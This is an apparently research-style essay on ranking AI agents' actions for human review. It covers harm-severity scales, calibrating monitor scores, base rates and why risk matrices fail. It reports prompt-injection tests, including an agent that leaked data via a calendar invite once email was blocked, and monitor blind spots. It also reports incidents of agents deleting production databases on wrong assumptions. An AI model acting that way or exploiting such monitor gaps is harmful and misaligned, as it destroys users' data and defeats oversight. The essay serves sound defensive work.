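A program grades each completed harmful action by checking for privilege, then scope, then irreversibility, and stops at the first that applies. Sharing a file is therefore L5 for privilege, even though it also reaches another person, which alone would make it L4. The run gets the level of its worst action, or L6 if two or more harmful actions escalate.

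The scale describes what an agent did, so an operator has to adapt it to grade actions that may turn out to be innocent. L0 and L1 don't help here, because they depend on whether the action was harmful and whether a control stopped it. The paper's table of tools is more useful. It lists the level each tool could reach if an attacker were behind the call and it succeeded. Deleting a file could reach L3 and sharing one could reach L5. Creating a calendar event could reach L2 or L4, depending on who is invited.

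Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 runs in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, calendar and file storage. In each run, the agent read something containing a planted instruction to do harm. Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack achieves its goal. The severity scale revealed two cases in which that rate was misleading.

One defence removed the agent's dangerous tools, including the one for sending email. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%, with 55 runs in each condition. But one of the 55 defended runs still reached L4. Unable to send an email, the agent created a calendar event titled "Important message!" and invited the attacker's address. AgentDojo recorded this run as a successful defence because it checked for an email.

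The other defence, called spotlighting, put markers around untrusted text to help the model tell it apart from real instructions. It cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, with 50 runs in each condition, but the number of runs that reached L5 or L6 rose from one to three.

The counts are very small. One leak proves that an agent can take a harmful action even when the attack success rate is 0%, but it can't show how often this happens. The evidence that spotlighting made the worst outcomes more common is much weaker. If spotlighting had no effect on them, four such runs would still split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, about 62% of the time. The fall from 24 successful attacks to 20 could easily be chance too. And all 94 harmful runs came from just one of the four models tested, GPT-4o mini, which is older and cheaper.

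Owiredu-Ashley also asked three newer models to grade 188 of the runs from a plain description of each step. Their grades had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individually, the models gave exactly the same level as the program in 86% to 97% of runs. But all three gave L4 to the only three runs that the program had graded L6, in which the agent sent information to an outside address and then deleted something.

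The judges' mistake may be partly due to their instructions, which asked for the single worst outcome. In these runs, that was the outside email. On the scale, that email is L4 and deleting a message is L3, so the severity doesn't clearly rise from step to step. The deletion matters mainly because it could make the leak harder to discover. L6 would be clearer if it were defined as any chain of steps that do more harm together than they would separately.

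A larger problem for setting stakes is that the scale ignores how sensitive the asset is. Sharing a lunch menu with a colleague could reach L5, while deleting the only copy of the user's customer records could reach only L3. An operator who treated the levels as stakes would review the sharing of the menu before the deletion of the records.

The order of the checks is debatable too. Sharma and colleagues rank an irreversible action on the user's own property above a reversible one that affects somebody else, whereas Owiredu-Ashley does the reverse. Putting irreversibility first, as *Ajar* does, seems better for agents that run infrastructure, where the worst accidents often destroy the operator's own data. The order matters less for an office assistant whose main danger is leaking information, because a leak is usually both external and irreversible and so ranks high either way. Grading each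 property separately avoids choosing one order for every kind of agent.

### Fixed tables, model judgements and look-ups

An operator can assign grades by using a fixed table, asking a model, or looking up facts about the environment. A fixed table takes the least compute and always gives the same action the same grade. Anyone can inspect it, and an agent cannot use persuasion to get a lower grade.

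A simple table for security work might have five classes of action: reading data, writing a change that the agent can undo itself, sending a message beyond the team, spending money or quota, and deleting something that only a backup could recover. These classes are easy to apply. "Write" and "delete" separate actions by reversibility, "send" identifies actions that reach beyond the user, and "spend" covers a kind of loss that has no level on the L0 to L6 scale. But "read" covers both a test token and a root credential, so the classes capture little about privilege or sensitivity. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an even shorter table that partly fixes this. Its top tier is for calls that move money or send out a credential, its middle tier is for other messages, shared data and deletions, and its bottom tier is for reversible changes that affect only the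 user.

Tool suppliers can provide some of the labels. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, a supplier can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. By default, a tool with no labels counts as the worst case. Under the standard, operators should not trust labels from untrusted suppliers, since a tool marked read-only could still delete files.

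Even honest labels are coarse. Waghmare and Sufi compared what such labels implied about reversibility with their own draft ratings of 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. Under a policy that required approval for anything the operator could not restore exactly, relying on the suppliers' labels would have exempted 20 tools rated risky in the draft and required approval for 41 rated safe. But the draft ratings are not very reliable. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with 75 and usually wanted a higher grade for the others.

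Any table that scores actions by tool name has a deeper weakness, because the harm can depend more on the arguments than on the tool. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an agent has to raise a user's standing rent payment, and an attacker wants it to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool. A table can partly handle this with separate entries for different arguments, as Owiredu-Ashley's does when it checks who is invited to an event, but it cannot realistically have an entry for every possible shell command.

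A model can grade a command that no table lists. Its grades should be more consistent between sessions if it is given fixed examples, like those on Anthropic's severity scale, where leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. To write these examples, the organisation also has to decide in advance which harms are comparable.

The agreement among Owiredu-Ashley's judges is encouraging, but he compared them with a program that applied the same scale. Shang and colleagues compared models with people on a simpler question, whether an action was safe. The majority verdict of five models matched the human verdict in 66 of 84 cases. When all five models agreed, their verdict matched the human one 97% of the time. If grading stakes works similarly, disagreement among models is a good reason to ask a person or use the higher grade.

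A model can also overlook what a command does. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI suggested rating a browser search tool as having no effect, missing an option that writes the results to a file. Perhaps more often, the model lacks the information it needs. For example, the text of a command to upload code may not show who can see the destination.

A monitor can look that information up. Anthropic added two such look-ups to Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically checks agents' actions. Before the agent pushes code to a remote repository, the system finds out whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work, the system checks the repository's status to see what would be lost. The command may be harmless if there is no uncommitted work, but a week of uncommitted work may be impossible to recover. Anthropic reports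 that auto mode missed 7% of an outside tester's synthetic attacks, down from 12%, after changes that mainly gave it more context of this kind.

A look-up can go further and search for a way to undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) starts from a snapshot of the current state and searches backwards for actions that would reverse what the agent proposes to do. An exact inverse earns full credit, while an action that only compensates for the change loses credit for whatever it fails to recover. Some kinds of undo count only if a condition still holds, such as a time limit that has not passed. An external side effect earns no credit. The paper compares this method with asking a model to answer "reversible" or "irreversible". The search takes more work to set up, but it produces a testable claim that a specific sequence of actions would restore the earlier state.

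The methods work best together. A table can handle routine actions, look-ups can answer factual questions about the rest, and a model can interpret commands that neither covers. If all three fail, the cautious default is a high grade, which Waghmare and Sufi also give to tools they do not recognise. However, unrecognised actions then take up reviews that truly dangerous ones may need. Operators should track how many grades come from the default and add table entries for the most common cases.

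### The same command in different places

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a database is routine during development and catastrophic in production. The study gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects. In some tasks, the only sign of danger was in the project's files, such as a configuration setting or a note in the documentation. Even the best model took harmful actions more than 54% of the time. The tasks deliberately contained hazards, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But the result is still a reason not to rely on an agent's own belief about whether it is working in development or production.

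The PocketOS agent had such a belief. While working in staging, a copy of a system used for testing, it hit a credential problem and decided to delete a storage volume. In its later explanation, which Financial Express quotes, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A monitor that read the agent's description of the task could easily have made the same assumption and given the deletion a low grade. Looking up which environments used the volume would have exposed the mistake.

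According to Abdelwahab, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Deleting the same data therefore deserved a different grade for irreversibility depending on how the agent did it. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

Backups may not fully reverse a deletion. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that the backups restored only part of the data. A grader that checked only whether backups existed would have rated the deletion as reversible. It would also have needed to check how recent and complete they were, and whether the agent's command could delete them too.

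Agents can also mistake who owns a resource. In Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. To avoid repeating the agent's mistakes, a grader should start from the resource's exact identifier, look up its owner and every environment that uses it, and apply the highest grade among them. If the records don't show whether a resource is for testing, treating it as production is safer.

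*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* suggests that agents often aren't more careful when the stakes are high, so p may not fall as L rises. Across 16 models, agents obeyed instructions from someone without authority in 45.9% of runs when the result was reversible, and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials. When the instructions came from planted text, the rates were 16.4% and 12.2%. An operator should not assume that a high-stakes action is probably fine because the agent would have thought harder about it.

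### Harm spread over several steps

Some actions cause harm only in combination. A tool that searches emails may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, depending on what else the agent can do. The Model Context Protocol blog cites programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it out, though each step may look ordinary.

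Tests of agents confirm that checking steps separately can miss this. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) studied skills, packages that give an agent extra abilities. In one set of tests, attacks almost never succeeded when the agent used each skill alone, but succeeded more than 33% of the time when it combined them. *SciTrace* (2026) examined scientific tasks in which a monitor had approved every call although the whole run was unsafe. In one, the agent searched a database of pathogen genomes, looked up genes for antibiotic resistance and then asked for a protein's structure. A check on the whole sequence caught 78.8% of such cases. In information science it caught 64.3%, possibly because data theft follows different patterns from the laboratory work the check was designed for.

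The stakes of a step should therefore include the difference it makes to everything the agent has already done. If H is the history so far and *a* is the next action, then

L(a | H) = L(H and a) − L(H)

Suppose that reading a customer table inside the company and sending a request to an unfamiliar website each have stakes of 1. Together they could leak the table, which has stakes of 500. If the agent reads the table first, the read keeps its stakes of 1 and the later request gets 499. The two add up to 500, so the leak counts only once, and the high stakes go to the request, which a reviewer can still stop.

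Grading each step alone is usually enough. The sequence needs grading when earlier actions would change the answer to one of the four test questions. If the agent already holds private data or a credential, any outgoing channel becomes more sensitive. If it has deleted the backups, the next deletion becomes irreversible. Deleting one record may be trivial, but deleting ten thousand from the same table is a large loss, so repeated small actions on one asset need a running total like the one in *The Irreversibility Budget*. Deleting logs or sent messages deserves a higher grade after a suspicious action than before one, because it could keep anyone from discovering that action.

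Waghmare and Sufi tested a simple version of this idea on recorded runs. Once the agent has read any data, their session guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one. A simpler rule that paused the agent before changes but not before reads would have caught 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating web page fetches as a way to send data out, since the agent can put data in the address it requests. The benefit may be smaller for agents without web access.

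A reviewer also needs to see the earlier actions that raised the grade, so the queue entry should include them. If the entry shows only a request to an unfamiliar website, the reviewer may approve it without knowing that the agent read the customer table an hour earlier.

A monitor that looks back over only one session would miss an agent that copies customer data to a file today and uploads the file tomorrow. Attaching the history to the asset solves this, because a file containing customer data stays marked as highly sensitive whichever agent opens it. But a longer history affects more actions. If one sensitive read raised the grade of everything an agent did for the next month, most actions would be graded as high-stakes, and the grades would no longer help a reviewer choose among them. The list of approved destinations in Waghmare and Sufi's guard limits this, and marks on files could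 also expire once someone has removed the sensitive data.

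## Turning suspicion scores into probabilities

Expected harm is an action's stakes multiplied by the probability that it is harmful. A suspicion score of 8 out of 10 only ranks the action above those scored 7 and below those scored 9, so multiplying the score by the stakes does not give expected harm. An action scored 8 is not necessarily twice as likely to be harmful as one scored 4, and where harm is rare, even the action scored 8 may have less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

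If every score were too high by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. But on a scale from 1 to 10, the highest score is only ten times the lowest, while the true probabilities may differ by a factor of several hundred. Suppose that on the 10,000-action day described earlier, the monitor gave scores of 9, 5 and 1 to actions whose probabilities of harm were 2%, 0.2% and 0.01%. With stakes of 1, 30 and 1,000, ranking by score times stakes would avert 47.0 units of loss, compared with 51.5 for ranking by true probability times stakes. With stakes of 1, 3 and 9, it would avert only 1.4 units, compared with 2.5. Ranking by suspicion alone would also avert 2.5, so in that case multiplying raw scores by stakes would be worse than ignoring stakes.

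### How far off the scores can be

Language models that judge other models' work tend to be better at ranking it than at rating it on a scale. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 language-model judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Every judge ranked pairs of answers better than chance, although the median judge agreed with the workers on only 63% of pairs. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Correcting a judge's average rating is not enough to close this gap. One judge's average was only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, yet it accepted about 17 percentage points more answers because its ratings bunched near the cutoff.

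Models also tend to be overconfident when they state a probability directly. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to pick the better of two answers and say how confident they were. The researchers measured expected calibration error, which groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 12 percentage points for the best model, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4, 26 for GPT-4.1 and 74 for the worst. Newer models may do better, but accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of models trained to recognise unsafe content, two of the strongest classifiers gave less reliable confidence estimates than another model.

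None of this evidence concerns suspicion of agents' actions, so an operator can't use it to work out how to correct a particular monitor's scores. But it suggests that the correction could be large and may differ greatly between monitors.

### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

*Calibration* replaces each score with an estimate of how often actions with that score are harmful. The operator collects actions that people have labelled harmful or benign, fits a map from score to probability, and tests it on labelled actions held out from the fitting. The map should be monotone, meaning that a higher score never gets a lower probability, so that chance variation in a small sample can't reverse the monitor's ranking.

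Logistic calibration, also known as Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here *s* is the score, *a* sets how steeply the probability rises, and *b* moves the whole curve up or down. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It starts with the observed share of harmful actions at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the share falls as the score rises. Suppose 2 of 200 actions with a score of 7 were harmful, 1 of 200 with a score of 8, and 6 of 100 with a score of 9. The share falls from 1% at 7 to 0.5% at 8, so the method pools those two scores and gives both a probability of 3 in 400, or 0.75%, while 9 keeps its observed 6%.

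Logistic scaling is probably a better starting point than isotonic regression for a monitor that scores from 1 to 10. It has only two numbers to estimate, and such a monitor usually has few harmful examples to learn from. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends logistic scaling as the safer fallback because isotonic regression fitted noise in the data when the scores took few distinct values, as they do on a 1-to-10 scale. Isotonic regression worked very well in one test in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), where it cut the calibration error of a model's stated confidence from 0.32 to 0.04. In another test, where the error was already only 0.014, it raised the error slightly.

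Each monitor needs a separate map for each question it answers. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses on four qualities, and the researchers fitted a separate isotonic map for each combination of model and quality, mostly from 300 scores by an expert panel. The models gave lower scores than the panel, so the maps raised them. This narrowed the range of scores, because the maximum was still 5.

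A monotone map cannot reverse the order of two actions, although isotonic regression can create ties. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 calibration methods, some of them not monotone, and 14 significantly reduced the judges' errors. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. The suspicion-only rule uses only the order of the scores, so an operator who follows it gains almost nothing from calibration. The size of the probabilities matters once the operator multiplies them by stakes.

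### Finding labels when harm is rare

The hard part of turning suspicion scores into probabilities is getting labels. A team that labels only the actions it reviews will know little about low-scoring actions, because it rarely reviews them. A random sample includes low-scoring actions but few harmful ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains an average of 0.5 harmful actions.

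If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen actions and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 clean checks. In the 10,000-action day, 81 of the 100 reviews under the pL ranking went to critical actions based on a probability of 0.01%. An operator could rarely measure a probability that small and would have to extrapolate it from higher scores.

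Splitting the probability into two parts makes better use of scarce labels. By Bayes' rule,

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × ℓ(s)

where π is the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, and ℓ(s) is the likelihood ratio of the score. Ordinary traffic shows how often benign actions get each score, since nearly all of it is benign. Harmful actions that the operator stages as tests show how often harmful ones do. The operator then estimates π separately.

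The weakness is that staged harm may not resemble real harm. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one collection of simulated agent runs and tested them on another. None ranked the new runs better than chance. A language model that read the agent's actions, with no training on either collection, scored a randomly chosen hijacked run above a clean one 93% of the time. That is encouraging for such monitors, but good ranking in a new setting doesn't mean the old probabilities still hold. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), models estimated whether a safety filter's decisions were right. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best model had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its accuracy. The operator should recheck the map from scores to probabilities after changing the agent, the monitor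 or the monitor's instructions.

The map also needs a separate check in each stakes tier, because an average over all actions can hide a serious error in one tier. Suppose critical actions make up 1% of the total, and the map gives them a 0.1% chance of harm when the true rate is 1%. Their expected loss is then ten times the figure used to rank them, but this adds only 0.009 percentage points to the average error over all actions.

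*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an extreme case, a detector of planted instructions whose calibration error was 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error looks acceptable because the test had 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so the harmless ones dominated the average. The 0.91 is hard to interpret, though, because when harm is rare, even a perfectly calibrated monitor gives most harmful actions a low probability and so has a large error on them. The figure mainly shows that the detector missed the attacks.

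A fairer check groups actions by something the operator knows in advance, such as their tier. Within each tier, the predicted probabilities for a random sample of actions should add up to roughly the number of harmful actions in the sample. If a tier has too few harmful examples to fit its own map, the operator can use the same *a* for every tier and fit only *b* separately. This suits a tier that differs only in its base rate, because changing the base rate shifts the curve without changing its slope.

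### What the base rate does to a flag

How many of a monitor's flags are false alarms depends on the base rate. If a threshold has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the probability that a flagged action is harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a million actions, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | One action in 10,000 is harmful | One action in 1,000 is harmful |
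|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Benign actions flagged | 9,999 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged action is harmful | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but a flagged action is about nine times as likely to be harmful in the second. A probability measured on a test set in which half the actions are harmful would be wrong for both.

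Tests on agents give similar results. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained scored hijacked sessions above clean ones 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were of a kind that looked suspicious. It could also differ between tiers. If harmless production work often looks odd, a high score there is weaker evidence than the same score on routine work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that about 6% of its detector's flags would be correct if 1% of runs failed, and recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

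Serious alerts can be much rarer than that. In March 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them on deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for cases such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, counting those raised on tests.

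The number of alerts may differ from the number of harmful actions, since some alerts may be false and the monitor may have missed some harmful actions. If the monitor would have recognised every top-level case, finding none in 20 million runs puts the true rate below about one in seven million. That limit doubles if it would have recognised only half of them. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged everything employees reported separately, but employees can only report what they notice. Whether or not the monitor missed any top-level cases, a company with this record could not calibrate the top of its scale from real incidents. It would have to rely on staged ones, which it should exclude when it estimates the base rate.

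### Which base-rate errors change the ranking

An operator with so little data may get the base rate wrong by a factor of ten. Fortunately, this often makes no difference to which actions reviewers check. When p is small, Bayes' rule simplifies to p ≈ πℓ(s), so if reviews are equally costly and effective,

priority ≈ π × ℓ(s) × L

If π is the same for every action, overestimating it tenfold makes every priority ten times too large but doesn't change their order. The error still matters for decisions that depend on absolute amounts, such as how many reviewers to hire.

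The approximation fails when some probabilities are high, because p cannot exceed 1. For example, suppose one action has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and stakes of 1, and another has a likelihood ratio of 100 and stakes of 50. At a base rate of one in 100,000, their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.05, so the first has priority. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the first is already 91% likely to be harmful, and its probability can't rise much further. The expected losses are then 0.9 and 4.5, so the second has priority.

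A tier's base rate multiplies its priorities just as its stakes do, so base rates that differ between tiers change the ranking even when every p is small. In the 10,000-action day, harm was equally common in every tier. Suppose it were instead ten times rarer among critical actions. An operator who still assumed one base rate for all tiers would avert 10.0 units of loss with 100 reviews, barely more than the 9.2 from ranking by suspicion alone. With the right base rates, the same number of reviews would avert 14.1, so most of the benefit of weighting by stakes would depend on knowing that harm was rarer among critical actions.

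Base rates can also depend heavily on what has just happened to the agent. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated faults such as missing files and blocked web pages. They classed 66.8 of every 1,000 steps as harmful in runs with a fault, compared with 0.41 in successful runs without one. The experiment used tasks in which faults were likely to cause trouble, so the difference may be smaller in everyday work. Still, whether the agent has just hit an error could be as useful for setting base rates as the stakes tier.

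Estimating a base rate for each tier runs into the shortage of harmful examples again. If reviewers check 500 critical actions and find nothing, a literal estimate of zero would mean that nobody ever reviewed a critical action again. A safer estimate starts from the overall rate and moves away from it as evidence accumulates:

π for the tier = (h + mπ) / (n + m)

The π on the right is the overall rate, *h* is the number of harmful actions among *n* randomly checked ones, and *m* sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate. With an overall rate of one in 1,000 and *m* = 2,000, the 500 clean checks lower the tier's rate only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

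### When too many actions share the top score

Thresholds can fail when many actions get the same score. Suppose reviewers can check 2% of actions, but the monitor gives 10% of benign actions the highest score. The strictest threshold that flags anything then flags five times as many actions as reviewers can check.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this minimum the saturation floor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, and found that it can be high. They tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent runs and gave each run the highest score that any of its messages received. Some monitors gave the top possible score to between 10% and 31% of benign runs. When at most 2% of benign runs could be flagged, five of the six combinations of three main monitor designs and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold. Single actions should tie at the top score less often, because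 a long run has many chances to reach it.

Ties can also leave much of a budget unused. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign runs, over the researchers' main budget of 10%. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful runs. No threshold lay in between, because the model gave whole-number scores.

Averaging several answers from the monitor creates more possible scores. Five samples on a scale from 1 to 10 allow 46 different averages. But averaging only helps if the samples differ, and the monitors behind those five failures already averaged five samples. An operator should also check whether a sudden increase in ties comes from a fault. In one of the researchers' trials, a monitor reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The number of distinct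 scores fell from 303 to 10, and the monitor became no better than chance.

Stakes can break the remaining ties. Actions with the same score have the same estimated probability if their tiers have the same base rate, so the reviewer can rank them by stakes, adjusted for the cost and effectiveness of each review. Suppose 1,000 actions share the top score: 900 have stakes of 1, 90 have stakes of 30 and 10 have stakes of 1,000. Reviewing 100 at random would cover 10% of the group's expected loss on average, whereas reviewing the 100 with the highest stakes would cover 93%.

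Using stakes only to break ties between suspicion scores doesn't require converting the scores to probabilities, so an operator could do it before collecting any labels. But it will hardly change the suspicion-only ranking if the monitor rarely gives two actions the same score.

### Counting the stakes twice

A monitor's score depends heavily on what the operator asks it to judge. Pramod and colleagues included runs in which the agent refused a harmful request. When they asked monitors about the intent behind the conversation's tasks, nine of ten models gave the harmless refusal an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. Most models gave it about 1 when asked about the agent's own action instead.

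If a monitor is asked how dangerous an action is, its score will probably already include the stakes, so multiplying by stakes counts them twice. If the score rises in proportion to stakes, actions are ranked by pL², and an action with a thousand times the stakes gets a million times the weight. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on innocent work in important systems.

To test whether the monitor's scores include stakes, the operator can take a recorded action, change only the asset from a test system to a production system, and have the monitor score both versions. The user's request should change to match, so that the agent has equal permission in each. For example, a user asks an agent to delete an old table from the test database, and the agent does so. In the second version, both the request and the deletion concern the production database. The second deletion has higher stakes,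 but the agent is no more likely to be doing something wrong. If the score rises from 3 to 7, the monitor is including stakes. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the operator should average the change over many such pairs.

The remedy is to ask for likelihood and severity separately. When Jha and colleagues had a model search recorded runs for harmful behaviour, their prompt had separate fields for confidence, severity, reversibility and the kind of asset affected. They told the model to base confidence on how directly the record supported its finding, "not how severe the harm would be". An operator could calibrate the confidence field against labelled actions and use the other fields in grading L.

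Severity may still influence a model's confidence even when the model reports the two in separate fields. Human experts agreed with the model's severity labels in 89% of the cases they checked, but that doesn't show that its confidence was unaffected by severity. The operator should repeat the asset test on the confidence field alone. It might also help to score confidence in a separate request, before the model has written anything about severity.

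Calibrating each tier separately can correct double counting even if the monitor's question stays the same. If the monitor adds two points to everything in production, an 8 there is equivalent to a 6 elsewhere. Calibrating on labelled production actions will correct for this through the tier's own value of *b*. This works only with enough labels, and the highest tiers usually have the fewest, so changing the question is more practical for them.

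However, some of the rise in a score may be justified, because unexplained access to a sensitive asset can itself be evidence of harm. In the codebook that Jha and colleagues used for grading, the severity of reading files outside the task depends on what the agent reads, from low for files it produced itself to high for private contents or secrets. The codebook also counts trying to open a protected file without clear authorisation as harmful in itself, and gives repeated attempts a medium severity even if the system blocks them.

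The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. Suppose agents read a test password in 200 of 10,000 harmless repairs of a failing test, and a production password in 2. In 100 harmful runs, they read each password in 10. Reading the test password is five times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, and reading the production password is 500 times as common. A monitor would be right to treat reading the production password as much more suspicious, even before accounting for what that password could open.

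The operator can separate the two effects by also running the asset test on tasks that do not call for the asset. If the user asked for the production change, a higher score suggests that the monitor is counting stakes. If nothing in the task explains the access, at least part of the rise may be justified by the evidence, and the operator can use labelled examples to estimate how much. Hiding the asset's identity from the monitor would prevent double counting, but the monitor could then no longer tell that an agent repairing a test had opened the production password.

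## Choosing the weights

Grades such as "high" for irreversibility and "medium" for reach put actions in order, but the priority rule needs a number to multiply by a probability. That number is the *weight*, which represents the stakes of a class of actions. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because doubling all of them doubles every priority. By using weights of 1, 30 and 1,000 in the 10,000-action day, the operator treats one harmful critical action as being as bad as 1,000 harmful routine ones.

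### Ranks are not quantities

The quickest way to get weights is to number the severity grades 1, 2 and 3, number likelihood the same way, and multiply the two. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) argued against relying on such tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and the first objection is to the numbers themselves.

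Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ranks put things in order, but the ratios between them mean nothing. Raw suspicion scores have the same limitation. Krisper lists several ways people number the same five grades, including 1 to 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose action A has very high likelihood and very low severity, and action B has low likelihood and medium severity. Under the first numbering, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, so B ranks higher. Under the second, which keeps the grades in the same order, A scores 16 × 1 = 16 and B scores 2 × 4 = 8, so A ranks higher.

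A risk matrix can also reverse the true order of two risks even when everyone agrees on the numbering. Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak would count as negligible and get a medium priority, while the large one would get a high priority. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

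Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than a random ordering when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose a matrix counts a probability of 1% or more as high and stakes of 100 or more as high. An action with a 0.9% probability of harm and stakes of 90 is low on both, although its expected loss is 0.81. An action with a 50% probability and stakes of 1 is high on probability, and an action with a 0.001% probability and stakes of 10,000 is high on stakes. The matrix ranks both above the first action, although their expected losses are only 0.5 and 0.1. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, points out that likely hazards are commonly mild and unlikely ones severe. The same would be true of agents' actions if operators guarded their most dangerous systems best.

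Defenders of matrices mostly reply that the critics have the wrong use in mind. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values them for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data. Talbot thinks that many of the complaints come from people who designed or used a matrix badly, and that few people use one for the analysis itself. This is a fair defence of a chart used in a meeting, but it doesn't apply to a review queue, where the product of the two grades is the analysis.

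Others have responded by changing the scale. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The grades are then exponents, so the operator should add them, not multiply them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested a related idea in two experiments with 2,699 people. Labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped people understand a matrix with unequal steps better than labels of 1 to 5 did. But a matrix was not always clearer than a short paragraph of text.

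An operator who has calibrated the suspicion score needs properly scaled stakes even more than one who has not, because stakes ranks do more damage when multiplied by true probabilities than when multiplied by suspicion ranks. In the 10,000-action day, using ranks of 1 to 3 for both suspicion and stakes wrongly puts a sensitive action with a 0.2% probability of harm ahead of a critical one with 0.01%. The ranking still averts 48.3 of the 51.5 units that the correct ranking averts, because ranks compress the differences between probabilities as well as those between stakes. If the operator multiplied true probabilities by stakes ranks of 1 to 3, the ranking would avert only 27.2 units, the same as ranking by suspicion alone.

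### Estimating loss in a common unit

The most direct way to set weights is to estimate what a harmful action in each class would cost. Suppose a harmful routine action takes an engineer half an hour to fix, at $100 an hour, and a harmful sensitive action takes 15 hours. A harmful critical action shuts down a production system, costing $50,000 in repairs and lost sales. The losses are $50, $1,500 and $50,000, and dividing each by $50 gives weights of 1, 30 and 1,000.

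Each harm estimate should average the possible outcomes of a harmful action, weighted by their probability. Using the worst case for critical actions and the typical case for routine ones is an easy mistake, and it would exaggerate the ratio between their estimates. Each estimate should also include losses to customers and other outsiders, which an accounting department may have no reason to record.

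Some teams may find it easier to estimate hours of recovery or the number of people affected. Hours work well for outages and deletions but badly for leaks, because a stolen database needs no restoring and so would get almost no weight. The weakness of counting people is that a wrong notification sent to a million customers would outweigh the exposure of 1,000 people's medical records.

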